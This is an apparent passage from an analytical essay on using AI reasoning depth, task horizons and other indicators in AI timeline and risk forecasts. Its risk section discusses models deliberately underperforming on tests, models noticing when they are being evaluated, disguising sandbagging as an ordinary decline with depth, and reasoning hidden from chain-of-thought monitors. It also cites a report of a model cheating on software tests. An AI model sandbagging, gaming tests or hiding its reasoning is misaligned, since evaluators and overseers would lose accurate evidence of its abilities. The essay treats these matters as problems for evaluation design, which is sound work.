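| METR's 50% task horizon | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | A doubling every 3 months or so |

Proof depth is the measure closest to what the author meant, but its two data points can't show whether the trend is linear or exponential, because a straight line and an exponential can each fit any two points. One of the points is also a guess about different models. ProLong has no results for DeepSeek-R1 or o3.

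The running sum is evidence against the forecast if each addition counts as a step, but the author was interested in problems where the solver has to find the steps, and a running sum provides them. The training experiments by Wang and colleagues are also evidence against it, because the training needed grew as a power of depth rather than exponentially. Those experiments were small and synthetic, so they weaken the author's reasoning but don't establish what happens in commercial models.

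The rival forecast did better on task length. Doubling every four to six months from one hour gives roughly 4 to 8 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate was higher, though its wide interval overlaps that range. The author had expected task length to grow faster than linearly but not exponentially, and one year of data can't rule that out. A quadratic curve fits METR's estimates for those 12 months only slightly worse than an exponential.

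The post also considered a jump from 4 steps to 1,000 in two years, if sequential reasoning turned out to be a single trick. In the original thread, the author thought two or three years might mostly settle this, which means between early 2027 and early 2028. The best measured model has already reached 1,000 if we count inferences but is nowhere near it if we measure depth, so someone should choose the measure before the deadline.

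### Optimistic claims that failed

Optimists have made similar mistakes. Lawsen's reply implied that models would do much better at the Tower of Hanoi once they no longer had to write long answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do much better when it could answer a few moves at a time. MAKER did succeed with one move per call, though its designers also supplied the procedure and used voting.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Programs had become good at reading some kinds of scan, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Someone who converts a depth score into hours of unattended work could easily make the same mistake of treating one skill as the whole job.

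Other optimistic predictions haven't reached their deadlines yet. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research put the chance of that at about 6%. Forecasters can also correct their predictions before a deadline. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

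### The record and its use in a new forecast

| Claim | Scope | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers become exponentially less likely to be correct, and training can't fix it (LeCun) | Independent, permanent errors | Formula holds, but the conclusion has been wrong so far | Error rates fell and models can recover |
| Logic puzzles show an inherent constraint (*ZebraLogic*) | Puzzles up to six by six | Wrong within that range | Later models solved most of the largest puzzles |
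| Models collapse on River Crossing (*The Illusion of Thinking*) | Three or more pairs, early-2025 models | Wrong as a general limit | Some puzzles were impossible, and another model solved much larger ones |
| Transformers can't reliably multiply larger numbers (Dziri and colleagues) | Models of 2023 | Overtaken | Written steps, better training and calculators |
| One pass allows only limited serial computation (Merrill and Sabharwal) | No written steps | Still holds, given a standard conjecture | The number of layers is fixed |
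| Models collapse at about eight disks (*The Illusion of Thinking*) | Whole solution in one reply, no tools | Held through 2025, but programs and MAKER get around it | Models execute long procedures unreliably |
| One more reliable step every N months | No value given for N | Undecided for depth, doing badly on task length | No repeated measurements of depth |
| Hanoi failures came from output limits (Lawsen) | Puzzles within the token limit | Mostly wrong | Short replies didn't remove the failures |

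These cases are few and famous, so they can't provide a failure rate for predicted limits in general. They do suggest trusting some kinds of evidence more than others. The limit that follows from a model's architecture still holds, though developers made it less relevant by letting models write out intermediate steps. The limits that researchers inferred from scores at the time were much less durable. The one proposed in *ZebraLogic* lasted about five months.

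A forecaster who expects growth in depth to stop should therefore name the cause and explain why training, longer reasoning or different software wouldn't remove it. The software is easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games, discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning and summarise earlier material, so its apparent limit was partly due to the memory settings. This account comes from the model's developer, but anyone can check whether changing the settings changes the score.

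A forecaster who expects growth to continue should test the proposed cause of today's failures by removing only that cause, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did with output length. If the failures remain, the forecaster needs another reason to expect them to go away.

For ProLong, this means treating GPT-5.5's depth of 16 to 20 as one model's result under one set of conditions. To make a forecast that can be scored later, a forecaster would specify the success rate, the correction for guessing, the token limit, whether tools are on, and the date by which a model is expected to reach a given depth. The LessWrong comment needed only a value for N and an agreed test to become such a forecast.

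## Using reliable depth in AI timeline and risk forecasts

Reliable depth is useful to a forecaster only if it reveals something that other measures miss, or reveals it sooner. Building permits are a leading indicator of construction because they usually rise first. Depth would be a leading indicator of what agents can do if models learned to reason through longer chains before agents could do longer jobs. This is plausible if agents fail mainly at stringing steps together, as METR argued in 2025, because developers may need months to build agents that make full use of a model's new depth.

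### Three tests for a leading indicator

One test of depth as a forecasting tool is whether unusually high depth for a model's date predicts unusually long task horizons in the next few models. The test has to compare generations because a tester can measure a model's depth and task horizon on the same day, so depth gives no lead time on that model's own horizon. No published series of depth measurements is long enough for this test yet.

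Depth does have a smaller, practical lead, because a puzzle test is much quicker to run than METR's suite. A developer could run the puzzle test every few days on a model still in training.

Another test is whether depth improves predictions for models left out of the fit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, is a strong alternative predictor. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that the 80% task horizon doubles with every five points of ECI. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the rule implies a doubling about every four months. A forecaster would predict newer models' horizons from ECI alone, then from ECI and depth together, and check whether adding depth reduces the errors.

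Few models have both of the measurements this test needs. The running-sum results are discouraging, because list length was so loosely related to task horizon that adjusting for it could easily have made predictions worse. But the only measure in Epoch AI's analysis that didn't allow tools did not accelerate when the others did. A test without tools can therefore provide information that a general index lacks, though that information may not be about useful work.

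The remaining test is whether developers can raise a depth score without making agents any better. If they can, the score will stop being informative soon after they start to care about it. *R-HORIZON* ran part of this test by training a model on linked problems. The score on long chains was easy to raise, but the model's ordinary mathematics improved too, so at least part of the gain was real. A full test would train one copy of a model on depth puzzles and another on ordinary problems, then compare them on long agent tasks.

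Depth has therefore not passed any of the three tests, mostly because the data for them don't exist.

### What published forecasts use instead

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, originally based its timelines on METR's task horizons. Its model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

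In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift and revenue as other starting points in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They criticised task horizons because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. Both problems apply at least as strongly to depth. For example, nobody knows how many deductive steps an AI would have to handle before a company no longer needed programmers.

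Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. He considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for current uplift. Starting from 1.04 takes 8.9 doublings and delays the date to about spring 2030. The forecast therefore shifts by about two years depending on the estimate of current uplift, which is based partly on employees' estimates of their own productivity.

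The revenue method uses the finding that the leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. The forecasters extrapolate that relation to the revenue they expect a company with an automated coder to have.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The methods also share one model of how AI progresses, so an error in that model would affect all of them.

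The group has so far erred in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave 70% to 90%.

In November the group found that it had also underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI R&D. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that its own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due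 to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that acceleration a chance of under 4%.

They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put only a 50% chance on its arrival before 2029. The five simple methods in the November update use research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running), self-reported productivity, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, uplift per point of ECI, and a toy model of AI improving itself. None of them extrapolates task horizons or depth.

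That is a large change to base mainly on one report, most of which outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. The new forecasts can't be scored until the end of 2027.

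#### The expert panel and METR's own staff

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their forecasts for METR's 80% task horizon. The survey opened on 20 April, when the longest was 1.5 hours:

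| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Even chance of 8 hours by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's median forecast for 2026 and came within 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The forecasts look too low so far.

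The forecasts for eight hours look even more cautious. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 requires about 1.4 doublings. Those would take six months at METR's 131-day doubling time, and less than ten months even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. A median of 2030 makes sense only for someone who expects a sharp slowdown, or who doubts that METR will be able to measure an eight-hour horizon at 80%.

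METR's own staff considered that second possibility. In late 2025, one of them informally polled colleagues about what the 50% task horizon would be at the end of 2026. Twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Respondents gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable number by then. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes at the time, so reaching 16 hours required 2.6 doublings in little more than a year.

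The 16-hour forecast has done well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but only five of its 228 tasks were that long. The 32-hour question is much harder to settle, since METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of 32 hours. METR's November update adds longer tasks, but someone will have to decide whether its results are comparable with the old ones. The staff were right to forecast the failure of the measure as well as its value, and a forecast based on depth also needs to allow for its measure failing.

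### A case where the indicators disagree

METR's task horizons have grown quickly in 2026, but the writer Ramez Naam sees much slower progress in AI companies' own work. In September he concluded that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks had stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. Using newer data, he now estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons based on ECI would be 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google.

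Part of this gap comes from METR's use of newcomers' times. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark-based estimates three to four times too long.

The two sides also emphasise different success rates. OpenAI reports that, from March to October, its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to these results, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives:

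| Task horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed, so both descriptions can be true of the same agents. The table is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% values are far below the shortest tasks used in the fit. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes adjustments that this one doesn't.

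The pattern would make sense if agents had become much better at long tasks but still failed many short ones because a request was unclear or a tool broke. More depth wouldn't prevent those failures. A depth trend might therefore predict the first row of the table quite well and the second row badly, although the second matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts an even wider gap for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on these tasks will be years to decades and the 90% horizon only hours or days.

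Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks allow automatic scoring, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. OpenAI's results suggest that he overstates the case, since agents also improved on real research tasks, and at a similar rate at the 50% level. His criticism is stronger as a warning about the horizon's absolute length, and it applies even more to depth puzzles, which share all three features and contain no real work.

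Another measure, METR's "expenditure horizon", gives credit for partial progress on an open-ended problem, which neither depth nor task horizon does. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimates from $0 to $3,300 for six models that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the top of that range would buy 22 hours of a person's work. METR considers the human costs very uncertain.

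### How far a depth result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, agents will complete week-long tasks (40 hours of human work) at an 80% success rate. A new model then doubles the previous model's reliable depth on a freshly generated test. The test uses unbranched chains, so the number of inferences has also doubled. How much should the forecaster change the 30% estimate?

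The answer depends on how much likelier the doubling is if agents will reach the milestone than if they won't. Say there is a 60% chance of such a doubling if they will. If they won't, the forecaster needs to ask why not. Suppose that in 30% of those cases the cause is that models stop getting better at long reasoning, and the chance of a doubling is only 20%. In the other 70%, reasoning keeps improving and agents fail because of unclear goals, poor judgement or messy software. A doubling is then as likely as before. The overall chance of a doubling without the milestone is

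0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The odds go from 30:70, or 0.43, to 0.43 × 60/48 = 0.54, which is a probability of 35%. If depth hadn't doubled, the same rule would have lowered the forecast to 25%. All these inputs are invented, but changing them shows which ones matter:

| Assumption | Chance of doubling with the milestone | Chance without it | New forecast |
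|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 48% | 35% |
| A rise in ECI had already made the doubling likely | 85% | 80% | 31% |
| Even chance that the developer trained on similar puzzles, making a doubling 90% likely | 75% | 69% | 32% |
| Stalled reasoning is the only thing that can prevent the milestone | 60% | 20% | 56% |

The first three rows seem more realistic than the last, so a move of one to five percentage points is reasonable. A larger move would require evidence that depth is the main limit on agents, which the tests for a leading indicator would supply. A second doubling should usually count for less than the first, since both may come from the same change in training.

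Forecasters seem to reason this way about other benchmarks. METR (2025) reports that the median forecast of a threefold acceleration in AI progress would rise to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The forecasts would barely change if AI beat people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, because many forecasters already expected that to happen by 2027. The AI Futures Project made such a large change in November because the result was very unlikely under its model. A doubling of depth would surprise few people that much.

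### Evidence about risk

In a risk assessment, a shallow result rules out a long, harmful plan only for a model that has to do all the reasoning itself. The same model might translate the problem for a solver, or take one small step at a time inside a system like MAKER. Some harmful actions also need only a few steps.

The measurement may also be too low, either because of output caps or because the model underperforms on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and warns that capable models may moderate their performance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that METR judged deliberate underperformance by GPT-5 unlikely after having an AI review the model's reasoning and obtaining OpenAI's answers to a checklist. A low depth score can't support a safety claim without similar checks. Failing at depth 6 but passing at depth 12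 would be suspicious, but a model could also hide deliberate underperformance by imitating an ordinary decline with depth.

Public models may also lag behind the internal models that matter most. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that public models' scores alone are compatible with no lasting change in the rate of progress, and that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. An outside tester who finds that the newest public model has little reliable depth therefore learns little about the models a company uses internally.

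A deep result is more informative than a shallow one because a model can hide ability much more easily than it can fake it. If the problems are new and tools are off, a long run of correct answers is good evidence of real ability. It also weakens the argument that removing a model's solver or code interpreter would stop it from working out a complicated plan.

The result would be more worrying if the model reached it without writing out its steps. Developers can look for harmful plans in a model's chain of thought, but only while the model needs to write out its steps. In Redwood Research's tests, the limit was about two hidden steps. A rise from two hidden steps to ten would matter more for oversight than a rise from 20 written steps to 40. Risk assessors should therefore measure depth both with and without written reasoning. Neither measurement shows whether a model would use its reasoning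 to do harm.

Depth would be most useful as an inexpensive warning that a model needs a full evaluation sooner than planned. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used only five tasks, including a contest to speed up model training and a set of conceptual arguments. A developer could run a depth test on each new internal version and bring forward a full evaluation whenever the score jumped. A false alarm would take up some of the evaluators' time. If the score didn't jump, any evaluation already due should still go ahead on schedule.

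### A checklist for judging a depth-based forecast

1. **Can someone score it?** The forecast should state the task length, success rate, kind of work and deadline, and name who will judge the result.
2. **Is the depth measurement sound?** Look for a correction for guessing, the share of unfinished replies, the token limit and a statement about tools.
3. **Is it a series?** The same problems should cover at least five models, preferably including several generations from one developer.
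4. **What is the unit?** A doubling of depth and a doubling of the number of inferences can be very different achievements.
5. **Does depth add anything?** Ask for the error on later models with depth included and with a general index alone.
6. **Could training explain the rise?** Ask whether the developer trained the model on the same kind of puzzle.
7. **How did the forecaster get from steps to hours?** The range should reflect uncertainty about steps per hour, fatal errors and repairs.
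8. **Does it count tools once?** METR's agents already use them.
9. **What would have lowered the forecast?** If a rise in depth would have increased the probability, its absence should have reduced it.
10. **What happens if the measure fails?** The forecast should give a probability that the test runs out or its publisher stops reporting it.

A forecast that fails the first question can't turn out right or wrong, so the other answers hardly matter. If it fails only the fifth, the forecaster can leave depth out and use the general index.
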